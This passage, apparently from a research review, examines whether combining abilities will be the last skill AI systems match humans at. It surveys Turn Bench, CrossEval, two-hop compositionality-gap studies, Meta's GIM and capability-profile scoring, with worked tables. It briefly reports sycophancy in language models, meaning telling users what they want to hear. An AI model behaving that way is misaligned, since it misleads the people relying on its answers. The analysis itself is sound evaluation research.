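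One of the executive-functions prizes went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games by the developer quoted earlier and a partner. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes midway. In one run, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In Burnell and colleagues' terms, the model's monitoring worked but its control failed, which a test that only asked models to spot their mistakes would not have detected.

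In the battle games, the player has to find out which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent the next ten or so rechecking worse ones. By the time it committed to a choice, the rules had reversed, and it didn't explore again.

All five people who tried the battle games found them easy, but five is too few for a human baseline. Claude Haiku and Qwen3-30B are small models, so their failures may be weak evidence about the strongest systems. The developer also concedes that nobody has shown that a good Turn Bench score predicts good performance at real work.

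The competition also had trouble judging quality. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion article, reports that one grand prize went to an entry that critics called "blatant AI slop". The complaint suggests that even experts may struggle to agree on what makes a good test of these abilities, though an entry written by AI could still contain a sound test.

Poor measurement makes it easy to overestimate a weakness. A few striking failures can make it seem that machines lack an ability altogether, when a large study with proper human comparisons might show otherwise, as one did for persuasion. Poor measurement can also hide weaknesses, if models use a shortcut to pass familiar false-belief stories.

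But an ability that is hard to measure may also be hard to train, for the same reason. A developer can use any large set of questions with known answers to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, then train on the result, so calibration is unlikely to come last. It is much harder to score whether a model was right to defer to a junior colleague, or whether it understands why someone it has worked with for months has suddenly gone quiet. If part of metacognition or social understanding does come last, it will probably involve judgments like these, on which even people who know the situation well may disagree.

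## The case that combining abilities comes last, and the case against it

A Claude Haiku model called its half-finished farm a mistake, but it didn't act on that judgment and kept building. Some researchers expect failures like this to be the last to disappear. They think machines will match people at seeing, remembering and reasoning individually before they match people at combining these abilities.

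The claim is that a system could match a human baseline on every ability tested alone and still do worse than the same people on tasks that need several abilities at once. Integration here means using several abilities within one task. Long work raises further problems because small errors have time to build up. The rival view is that the system's weakest ability holds it back, and once that ability reaches human level, success on the combined tasks will follow without a separate last step.

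### Who makes the claim

Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book was titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, comes close to arguing outright that combining abilities comes last. In an article for IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, he suspects that the "main missing ingredient in AI so far" is "cognitive synergy". In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), the idea is that a mind needs different ways of learning for different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts and memory for skills, and that each must help the others when they face too many possibilities to search. For example, someone who has lost their keys could reason about every place in the house, but remembering that they came in with the shopping narrows the search to the kitchen.

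In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Jared Wigmore imagine a system that needs ten components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it may "hardly do anything at all". They also suggest that components built to work with others are harder to make than stand-alone ones, so a narrow program will beat a half-finished general system at any single task. If they are right, a project could be close to success and still have few results to show.

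That makes the theory hard to test, because poor results don't count against it. Developments since 2011 also fit it badly. GPT-5 got full marks on only two of the ten components on Hendrycks and colleagues' list and scored zero on memory storage. Yet by then, as Khoja and Hiscott note, the best language models were scoring well enough for gold medals at international olympiads in mathematics and programming. Goertzel and Wigmore admit that their numbers are a simplification, and they could answer that their components are parts of a design, not abilities inferred from tests. Even so, systems with very large gaps have been far more useful than the example suggests.

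*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) applies the claim to language models. It attributes hallucination, planning failures and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to missing coordination. Its evidence includes a control method that cut sycophantic errors from 11.4% to zero without retraining the model, which suggests that the model could already do better than it had been doing. But the proposed layer consists largely of checking answers and storing memories, and Burnell and colleagues count metacognition and memory as separate abilities, so one could equally say that the software supplied two missing abilities.

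In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus puts "integrated intelligence" fourth in a series of revolutions, after deep learning, knowledge graphs (large databases of facts) and reasoning. This fourth revolution builds on the other three and aims at systems that can act as agents. Forbus gives the clearest statement of an order, but he orders technologies by when they take off. The first three revolutions were still under way when he wrote, so he wasn't describing a machine that had matched people at everything else.

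More researchers say only that abilities interact. Burnell and colleagues write that their eight basic faculties overlap and build on one another, and they want developers to also test systems on real workflows. They don't predict that combining abilities will come last, and they expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Hendrycks and colleagues call their ten abilities "deeply interdependent" and note that many of their own tests need more than one. For instance, a theory-of-mind question needs both reasoning and general knowledge.

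*Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (2025) calls the lack of an integrated architecture one of AI's most profound limitations, without ranking it last. It also says that memory does not dynamically influence reasoning in most models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the gains Asawa and colleagues measured when they gave models access to their own history.

### Why combining might be a problem of its own

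Someone filling in a tax form has to decide when to rely on memory, when to look something up and when to calculate. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that a system with different modules for different situations often needs another module to choose between them. Without one, every module has to keep checking whether it should still be in control and, if not, which other module should take over. With ten modules, there are 90 possible handovers. Sloman considers this more complex, wasteful and prone to error than using a separate module to choose.

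This is probably the best argument for the integration claim, because tests of single abilities can easily miss the problem. In a memory test, the experimenter has already decided that the task calls for memory. A system could pass that test and a separate arithmetic test without having to work out which ability a problem needs.

The output of one ability also has to be usable by the next. Sloman mentions a difficulty from the early days of AI. If a program takes 20 minutes to find the rim of a teacup in an image, a robot can't use it to see and act at the same time. The program might score 100% on an untimed vision test and still be too slow to help a robot pick up the cup.

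Forbus describes a subtler mismatch between human and machine abilities. Engineers at Amazon write descriptions of their computer systems in a formal logic, and a program called a model checker searches the possible sequences of events for bugs, some of which appear only after more than 30 events. Forbus says machines have an overwhelming advantage over people at this kind of deep reasoning. But somebody must first turn the practical problem into formal logic. Forbus calls this step model formulation, and he thought people were still better at it when he wrote the chapter.

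The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem in systems built around language models. A model may identify the need for a stored fact but be unable to write a request in the query language its memory uses. Developers can describe the memory in the model's instructions, but this slows the system and makes it sensitive to wording. They can also train the model on correct requests, but that may erase some of its existing knowledge. The survey recommends a separate mechanism for coordinating the parts.

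None of these cases is decisive, because an opponent can explain almost any failure to combine abilities as a weakness in some untested ability. The teacup program lacks speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an ability, and model formulation looks like an ability too.

Training may be another cause. Goertzel writes in an article for IIIM that separate communities of researchers developed the algorithms for different mental functions and tuned each for its own tasks, so getting them to work together is "a tall order". This explanation fits a robot assembled from separate programs for vision, speech and planning well, but it is less convincing for a large language model, which learns facts, grammar and arithmetic in the same weights and from text that often combines them. Still, a developer who trains a model on mathematics problems and then on questions about photographs may give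 it little practice at reading a number off a picture and calculating with it.

### An engine and its weakest part

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind's overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which the weakest components ultimately limit. On this account, GPT-5's lack of lasting memory held back the whole system, and improving its calculus would not have helped much. Khoja and Hiscott, who say a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", expect researchers to fill in the missing "puzzle pieces" one by one, with no further stage after the last.

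The engine example also illustrates the opposite view. An engine built from parts made for two different cars wouldn't start, even if every part passed inspection.

Economists have more exact models of how a poor component spoils a product. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed one named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger disaster. He gave each worker a quality between 0 and 1 and multiplied the qualities together, so one careless worker lowers the value of everyone else's work. Charles Jones later used a "weak links" model in which good inputs only partly make up for bad ones. The harmonic mean is a simple example of this. The table applies rules of this kind to an invented system with one ability at 90% and another at 20%.

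| Rule for combining the two | Result | If the strong ability gains 10 points | If the weak ability gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: full compensation | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmonic mean: partial compensation | 32.7% | 33.3% | 45% |
| Minimum: weakest-link limit | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Product: Kremer's rule | 18% | 20% | 27% |

Under every rule except the average, improving the weak ability helps more than improving a strong one. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score is a sum of ten equally weighted parts, which amounts to an average. Ten extra points in mathematics therefore fully make up for ten missing points in memory, which doesn't fit their engine analogy.

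Taking the minimum of all ten components would be worse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero overall because they score zero on memory storage, which would hide all the progress between them. The weakest-link limit makes more sense when applied to one task at a time, counting only the abilities that the task needs. For example, memory storage would count for managing a kitchen renovation, which requires remembering last week's work, but not for writing a thank-you letter.

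### What 90% and 80% should add up to

Suppose a task requires reading figures off a chart and calculating with them. A model tested on each part alone reads 90% of the charts correctly and gets 80% of the calculations right. In 100 joint tasks, we would therefore expect it to misread 10 charts and get 20 calculations wrong.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, both occur in two of every 100 tasks, and the model succeeds in 72% (0.9 × 0.8). The success rate is lowest, at 70%, if the failures never coincide. It is highest, at 80%, if every misread chart belongs to a task where the calculation would have gone wrong anyway.

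Now suppose the model succeeds in 60% of the joint tasks, so it fails 40 in every 100. Failures of the two parts can explain at most 30 of those. Combining the parts therefore accounts for at least 10 of the failures, and for 12 if the parts fail independently.

But this conclusion holds only if each part is as hard in the joint task as it was alone. If the joint task has more crowded charts and longer sums, the model might read 80% of the charts correctly and get 75% of the calculations right. Since 0.8 × 0.75 is 60%, the score would show no loss from combining the two abilities. The conclusion also depends on the number of tasks. With 100 joint tasks, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 10 points either way, so the true rate could be close to 70%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is about three points.

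The joint score can also be above 80%, because one part of a task can make the other easier. A reader who can't read a smudged digit in a table may be able to work it out from the printed total. Such compensation could hide a loss from combining abilities elsewhere in the same task.

A drop in performance when a machine has to combine abilities doesn't show that it is behind people, since people also do worse when they have to handle several things at once. The machine's drop has to be larger than theirs.

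A machine can also trail people on joint tasks even if combining abilities causes no extra errors. Suppose people and a machine both score 90% on one part of a task and 80% on the other. If people fail the second part whenever they fail the first, but the machine never fails both parts of the same task, people will succeed in 80% of the joint tasks and the machine in 70%. With ten abilities at 95% each, joint success could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. A machine that matched people on all ten might therefore do much worse than they do when it had to use them together, as the integration claim predicts.

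In that case, though, the gap would close as the separate abilities improved. A system that succeeded 99.9% of the time on each of the ten would succeed on all ten together at least 99% of the time. If combining abilities were itself difficult, a gap could remain even then.

### Repairing the weakest ability

A joint score alone can't show why a system failed, and clinicians have a similar problem with patients. In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, says tests can reliably show that a brain-injured person plans badly, but that it is much harder to tell which of the processes behind planning is damaged. Goertzel replied that AI systems are easier to study, because a researcher can look inside them, make small adjustments and see what changes.

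One such adjustment replaces an ability's output with correct answers. In the chart task, the tester could give the model a reliable calculator, the correct figures from the chart, or both. The table shows what should happen under three explanations. The last assumes that the parts fail independently and that one in six attempts still fails when both parts work, the rate needed to reduce 72% to 60%.

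| Repair | No integration cost, parts as hard as when tested alone | No integration cost, parts harder in the joint task | Integration cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| Calculation always right | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Calculation and chart reading always right | 100% | 100% | 83% |

A score of 60% before any repair already rules out the first explanation. Repairing only the weaker ability raises the score under both remaining explanations, and a small test could easily miss the difference between 80% and 75%. Repairing both abilities distinguishes the two explanations much better. The model should then be right almost every time if the weakest ability was the whole problem, but it will still fail one time in six if combining was part of the problem, perhaps because it enters last year's figure in the calculator twice.

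The closest existing example is the set of Raven's puzzles that models solved much better from written descriptions than from pictures. Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gap to poor perception, which fits the weakest-ability account. But a written description removes the need to combine sight with reasoning, so the integration account also predicts better results.

In a fairer experiment, the model would describe each puzzle itself, and the same model would then try to solve the puzzle from that description in a new session. If the descriptions were accurate and the model solved the puzzles from them, but it failed when it did both at once, its difficulty would be in combining the two abilities.

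Even that result might not settle the argument, because a psychologist can count combination as one of the abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) lists "Information Integration & Control" as one of eight capabilities. Burnell and colleagues do something similar with their two composite faculties. Combining could be the weakest ability on such a list, in which case both accounts would be right.

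Listing integration and control as an ability doesn't make it easy to measure. At least 99% of the items in the workplace paper's collection of tests require it, so there are almost no items without it for comparison. The paper acknowledges that its statistical model may have difficulty estimating capabilities that nearly every item needs at a low level. Its items also rarely require much of any ability. None reaches the fifth level of difficulty on any of the eight abilities, and few reach the fourth. *GIM*, a test from Meta, takes the opposite approach and makes every problem require several kinds of thinking, but Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) interpret its category scores as views of one shared ability, not as measures of separate skills.

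A more useful question is whether combining abilities is one skill or many. A developer could train a model to calculate from charts and to remember spoken instructions, then test whether it had become better at remembering charts, a pairing it had never practised. If it improved more than separate practice at charts and memory would explain, combining would look like a general skill that could be the last to reach human level. If it didn't, each combination would need its own training, and the last to reach human level would probably be the ones developers rarely think to train.

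## Experiments on whether combining abilities costs extra

An experiment can measure how much difficulty combining abilities adds only if the parts of the combined task are no harder than the separate tasks. Some researchers have compared separate sets of prompts, while others have split the same question into its parts, and the choice of method makes a big difference.

### CrossEval's 58 combined scores

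*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models from 2024 on CrossEval, a set of 1,400 prompts. Seven abilities have 100 prompts each: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long context (working with very long documents). The other 700 prompts cover seven pairs of these abilities. For example, a prompt that combines coding with long context might require the model to find a bug in a large code base.

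Most of the prompts have no single right answer, so GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers first gave it three other responses to the same prompt, with ratings and comments from human experts. They then converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100. A score of 70 therefore doesn't mean a 70% success rate, and multiplying the scores for two abilities doesn't predict the score for the pair.

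Zhong and colleagues looked at the 58 cases in which a model's scores on two separate abilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of them, the combined score was lower than both separate scores, and in the other 20 it fell between the two but closer to the lower one. Across all models, the average score was 65.7 for separate abilities and 58.7 for pairs.

The researchers also tried changing one ability at a time by adding advice to a model's instructions. Advice about images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, while its combined score, on prompts that needed both abilities, rose by 4.6. Advice about reasoning raised the reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered the image score by 1.0, and the combined score fell by 3.5. Across two models, one ability improved while the other got worse in ten cases, and in nine of them the combined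 score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. This is good evidence that the weaker ability matters more to the combined score, but it doesn't show that combining the two lowers performance further.

### Were the combined prompts simply harder?

Zhong and colleagues tried to make the sets equally difficult by requiring each to have 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. But "hard" is defined differently for each ability. A hard English prompt contains at least five demands or needs specialist knowledge, while a hard image prompt might show five or more distinct objects in a cluttered scene. One hard prompt for coding with long context asks for a complete high-score system for an existing game, which would take a fair amount of programming even if the existing code were short.

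The two pairs that include Spanish allow a better comparison because their prompts are translations of the English prompts for reasoning or images, so only the language changes. For each pair, the table averages the published scores over the models that have scores for the pair and both of its parts.

| Pair | Prompts | Models | Combined score minus the weaker separate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context and coding | Newly written | 17 | −8.9 |
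| Images and reasoning | Newly written | 12 | −5.0 |
| Spanish and reasoning | Translated | 17 | −1.3 |
| Spanish and images | Translated | 12 | −0.6 |
| Coding and reasoning | Newly written | 17 | +0.3 |
| Tool use and reasoning | Newly written | 3 | +2.7 |
| Tool use and coding | Newly written | 3 | +4.1 |

Both large shortfalls come from pairs with newly written prompts. Where the underlying problems are the same, the shortfall is about a point. Models scored an average of 1.6 points lower on the Spanish reasoning prompts than on the original English ones, and most of that drop came from the six Llama and Reka models. The average drop for the 11 GPT, Claude and Gemini models was 0.3 points.

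So the combined prompts were probably harder, at least for the two pairs with the largest shortfalls. But translation is a mild test of combining abilities, because a model that reasons equally well in Spanish and English might still struggle to move between a diagram and a calculation.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the responses instead of GPT-4o, combined scores clustered slightly above the score for the weaker ability rather than slightly below it. The weaker ability still had the most influence on the combined score, but the main figure of 38 out of 58 depends on GPT-4o's ratings.

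### The compositionality gap

A two-hop question makes it easier to compare a combined task with its parts. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model needs two facts, that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. A tester can ask for each fact separately and then ask the full question.

The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong as a whole, out of those whose two parts it answers correctly. If a model answers both parts correctly for 60 questions but gets only 45 of the full questions right, the gap is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 and found a persistent gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

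In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models. They used four kinds of question, including one that asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite and one that asks the model to add 100 to a number and double the result.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
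| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped too. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about o4-mini to show why it did so much better than GPT-4o, and Khandelwal and Pavlick don't guess.

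A plausible explanation for why reasoning would help is that a language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed sequence of layers. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the linking fact, here the author's name, but the later layers don't use it. If the name emerges in a late layer, too few layers may remain to look up the birth year. A model that writes down "John Boyne" can start again at the first layer with the name in its context.

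This makes the gap in models that answer immediately a poor measure of how far AI trails people, because people can think of the author before the year. A fair comparison would let the models do the same.

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model can reach it without combining anything. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama 3 model as it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, and found no sign of the director's name before the answer. The model may have learned a direct link between the film and the year.

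The gap also appears when the two facts are in different languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions despite answering both parts correctly.

### Making sure the model knows the parts

A model might also get a fact right once by luck and wrong the next time. The standard measure would count that mistake as a failure to combine. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds another check. The model must first give each fact consistently when asked in different words, and then answer each part of the question correctly by itself. The paper counts a failure to combine only if the model passes both checks and still gets the full question wrong.

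Their 390 questions concern historical dates. In one, the model must order the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War by date. Depending on the model, between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the usual check failed the stricter one. But the measured failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge explained just a small part of that rate.

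Three of the models gave correct and consistent answers about the dates 88% to 90% of the time. On questions about two events, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. These failure rates come from only 17 to 25 cases each, but the gap between DeepHermes-3 and Qwen3-8B is large enough that it is hard to explain by chance.

Failures became much more common as the number of facts increased, reaching 81% for Qwen2.5-7B on the longest questions. Some of that rise may be unrelated to combining facts. The two-event questions used only events more than 50 years apart, so the longer ones may have required finer comparisons. Yu and colleagues also examined 251 failures and found that 28% were due to scoring or format problems.

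Here too, letting the model reason before answering fixed most of the failures, 23 of the 32 by Qwen3-8B that were rechecked. With reasoning, its failure rate was between 19% and 29% regardless of question length, though it still failed about half the questions that asked which events came after a given one.

The evidence is less clear when the prompt supplies the facts and the model doesn't have to remember them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the failures don't extend to this case. But when Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts about family relationships, positions and numbers, it failed most of the 36 questions for which it could answer every part. They put the failure rate at 88.9%, but their results by type of question add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Both rates are high given that the prompt contained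 all the necessary facts. However, the model is small, and these questions may be harder than looking up an author's birth year.

### Does training on one combination help with others?

If combining is a general skill, a model trained on short chains of facts should also get better at longer ones. Yu and colleagues tested this by training LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. The table shows how often each version failed a question even though it could answer each part. The last three columns also include some questions with seven, nine and 11 facts respectively.

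| Number of facts in the training questions | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6, with heavier training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with heavier training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The model's knowledge of the dates barely changed, so it must have become better at using them together. But it improved mainly on the question lengths it had trained on. The heavier training on up to six facts cut failures by 51 points on six-fact questions but by only nine on eight-fact questions. Adding eight-fact questions to the training then halved the remaining failures on those questions.

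This suggests that models learn combinations one at a time. The evidence is modest because it comes from one type of question and limited training of small models. Training a large model on thousands of different combinations might produce a more general skill.

### One call or two

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the largest measured drop in success rate from combining skills. It tested models on pairs of newly trained skills, such as operations on digits and edits to records. Models succeeded between 0.9% and 7.6% of the time on average when they had to apply both skills in one call, but between 88% and 100% of the time when they applied the same skills to the same inputs in two separate calls. Weak individual skills therefore can't explain most of the difference.

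The extra difficulty of combining skills largely disappeared when a new digit skill was paired with a familiar operation, meaning one the model already knew and had met while learning the new skill. These combinations typically worked every time in a single call. The familiar operations were also different operations, so this comparison can't show whether familiarity or the operation itself made the difference. The result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that practice matters.

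*STaD* (2026) gives models targeted help with parts of a larger problem, much as a tester might supply the correct figures from a chart. It concludes that failures often come from how skills interact, and that strengthening only the skills needed early in a problem is unlikely to help. Models still failed to solve some problems even with the targeted help.

Combining abilities can therefore greatly reduce a model's performance when it has to do everything in a single pass. This is less of a handicap for current systems, which reason at length and can call themselves repeatedly. But either a person or the model has to decide where to split the task, and in the experiment with two calls, the researchers decided.

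### Item response theory

Real tasks rarely split as neatly as a two-hop question. One alternative is to write problems that need several kinds of thinking and estimate each model's overall ability from its scores. A simple average can mislead, because a model that solves 60% of a hard set may be better than one that solves 80% of an easy set.

Item response theory handles this by estimating the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the test-takers together. In its common two-parameter form:

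chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a, called discrimination, measures how sharply the problem separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a test-taker has a 73% chance if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and a 27% chance if it is one unit below. With a discrimination of 2, those chances become 88% and 12%.

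Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of results, which has a row for each test-taker and a column for each problem. The method places all the test-takers on one scale, but it can't show what the scale measures. If every problem needs both arithmetic and reading, θ will be some mixture of the two.

### GIM

Patel and colleagues used this method for GIM, Meta's 820-problem test of combined thinking. They tried to avoid problems that depend on obscure knowledge.

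One problem is the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, plus a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held. The textbook solution no longer works, and the solver has to track five constraints at once.

In another problem, a historian has a letter dated 4 October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The expected answer is that the meeting probably never happened, because ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, although this only shows that something is wrong with the letter. The researchers say the problem is hard because it requires noticing one anachronism, not because it has many steps. It may therefore test self-monitoring more than skill at combining abilities.

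Many GIM problems allow partial credit, so the formula has to predict a score between 0 and 1 instead of success or failure. Patel and colleagues first convert the score to its log-odds, y, which is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and a score of 0.88 becomes about 2. To avoid infinite values, they first move scores of 0 and 1 very slightly inwards. They then assume that

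y = a(θ − b) + γ + random error

where γ is the leniency of the AI judge that marked the answer. They used five judges, whose average marks differed by up to eight percentage points.

Once a, b and γ have values, each answer implies an ability of b + (y − γ)/a. A model's GIM score is the average of these implied abilities, weighted by a². For example, if one answer implies an ability of 1 and another, on a problem with twice the discrimination a, implies an ability of 2, the second gets four times the weight and the model scores 1.8. An answer lost to a technical fault is left out of the average. This mattered for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, where 2.3% of attempts failed and pulled its plain average below that of the next setting down.

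Patel and colleagues report results for 47 configurations of 22 models, because the same model can run with different amounts of reasoning. Several models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 units from more reasoning, and Google's Gemma 4 31B lost about one unit without it. But extra reasoning also helps with problems that need only one ability, so these gains don't show that it reduces any added difficulty of combining abilities.

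The best configuration got full marks on about 39% of the problems, but this figure understates how well it did on individual attempts. A problem counted only if the model averaged exactly 1 over repeated attempts, usually five. A model with an 83% chance of full marks on each attempt would get full marks on all five for about 39% of problems. The marks also depend on the judge's confidence, so a correct answer can score 0.95 if that confidence is only 95%.

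GIM can't isolate the difficulty of combining abilities, because it doesn't test the components separately. A model might fail the river problem because it recited the textbook answer, added the weights incorrectly, or lost track of one constraint while dealing with another. To tell these apart, a tester would also need to give the model the original puzzle, the weight calculations alone, and versions with two or three of the constraints.

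GIM also has no scores for people working without AI. Its 246 human participants could use any tools, including language models, and had five hours for 20 problems. The 15 best scored 1.73, slightly above the best model's 1.63, while the average participant scored 0.13. The researchers call this a pilot and warn that it can't separate people's own reasoning from their skill at picking a good AI answer. The results therefore don't show how hard the river problem would be for an unaided person.

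### Estimating what each test item demands

Jonathan Prunty and colleagues at the University of Cambridge use existing test items instead of writing new ones. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026), they estimate how much of each ability an item demands, then work out a system's abilities from the items it gets right.

They began with 18 capabilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 for "not needed" to 5 for a level that only a small minority of people would reach. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then rated more than 19,500 items from 22 existing tests. The two models' ratings hardly matched for attention and inhibitory control, or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both capabilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because items that required one capability often required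 certain others too.

The dropped capabilities matter for this question because someone who combines several abilities often has to suppress a habitual response or remember to return to an earlier goal.

For each ability, the margin is the system's level minus the level the item demands, with both on a logarithmic scale. A positive margin means the system has more than enough of that ability. The researchers then need a rule for turning several margins into one number, z, and they use a "soft minimum":

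z = intercept − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The intercept is the same constant for all the systems, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a chance of success. The temperature, τ, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes a plain average, so strengths can fully make up for weaknesses. As τ grows very large, only the smallest margin counts, which is the weakest-link limit.

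An item might need three abilities, with margins of 2, 2 and −1 and an intercept of zero. The plain average is 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 0.135, 0.135 and 2.718. Their average is 0.996, so z is almost zero and the chance is 50%. Under the weakest-link limit, z is −1 and the chance is 27%.

| Rule | Margins 2, 2, −1 | One strong ability improves by 1 | The weak ability improves by 1 |
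|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | 50% | 51% | 70% |
| Weakest-link limit | 27% | 27% | 50% |

The soft minimum gives sensible results when an ability improves but odd ones when a task requires more abilities. An item that needed only the weak ability would have a 27% chance of success under any of the three rules. Under the soft minimum at a temperature of 1, also requiring the two strong abilities raises that chance to 50%. Under all three rules, a combination does at least as well as its weakest ability would alone. Any added difficulty from combining abilities could therefore appear only indirectly, as a poor fit to the data or a low score for the ability the researchers call "Information Integration & Control".

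Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 using 20 synthetic test-takers with known abilities. They simulated the test-takers' answers at five temperatures from 0 to 2 and checked how well the method recovered the abilities. At a temperature of 1, the correlation between true and estimated values was at least 0.76 for every ability. The lowest correlation for any ability was 0.61 under plain averaging and 0.72 at a temperature of 2.

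At each temperature, the researchers used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the exercise shows which rule makes abilities easiest to estimate, not how abilities combine in real systems. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the question about real systems for future work. The temperature of 1 is therefore not evidence that AI systems partly compensate for their weaknesses.

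They then applied the method to six real systems from Google and OpenAI. On average, the systems scored highest for factual memory (5.6), social cognition (4.1) and language (4.0), and lowest for planning (2.0), instrumental reasoning (1.2) and object permanence (0.3), the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. Information integration and control ranked fourth of the eight, at 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 5 on it, and the other four scored roughly between 2 and 4.

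These results don't support the idea that machines are worst at combining abilities. They don't count strongly against it either, because a level on one scale isn't equivalent to the same level on another. The test items also come mainly from text, and nobody has used the method to profile people. Even with human scores, the estimates might not mean the same thing for people and machines.

### What the designs can and can't separate

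| Study | Same material for the parts and the whole? | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Only roughly, in the two pairs with Spanish | Large shortfalls in two pairs, about a point where the problems match |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | Yes | Gaps of 18% to 74%, smaller in larger models and reasoning models |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes, after checking that the model knows each fact | Many failures, most of which reasoning fixed in one model |
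| *When Skills Fail to Compose* | Yes | Near-total failure in one call, success in two |
| Patel and colleagues | No | No estimate of the cost |
| *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* | No, the method infers the parts from ratings | No estimate of the cost |

The studies that split the same material into parts are the best evidence that combining abilities can cause failures of its own. They also give reasons to doubt that combining will be the last human ability machines match, since the drop in performance was much smaller when models could reason in steps or had been trained on the combination. But most of these results come from small or older models and from narrow tasks. A strong model of late 2026 may have almost no trouble with two-hop questions and still do worse when it has to combine a diagram, a conversation and a plan than when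 it handles each separately.

None of these results compares machines with humans on how much performance drops when abilities are combined, which is the comparison that matters for judging what AI will match last.

### An experiment that would isolate the cost

A better experiment could use 1,000 charts, each with a calculation on its figures, and test people and a machine in three conditions. In the first, they read the chart in one step and do the calculation in another, using the figures they wrote down. In the second, they do the whole task at once with a list of the steps. In the third, they get the question without the list.

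The first condition passes on the test-taker's own figures so that it includes ordinary reading errors. It would leave them out if the tester supplied the correct figures, as in the repair tests. Using the same charts in every condition also avoids assuming that the two kinds of error are independent, as the prediction that 90% and 80% should give 72% does. The invented results below show how to read the outcome.

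| Condition | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate steps | 72% | 80% |
| Whole task, with the steps listed | 68% | 79% |
| Whole task, question only | 60% | 76% |

The machine's score drops 12 points between the first condition and the last, and people's scores drop four, so combining lowers the machine's score by eight points more. Four of the machine's 12 points are lost from doing both steps together, and eight from having to work out what the steps are. The machine also trails people by eight points in the first condition, where it doesn't have to combine anything. Better chart reading or arithmetic should close that part of the gap.

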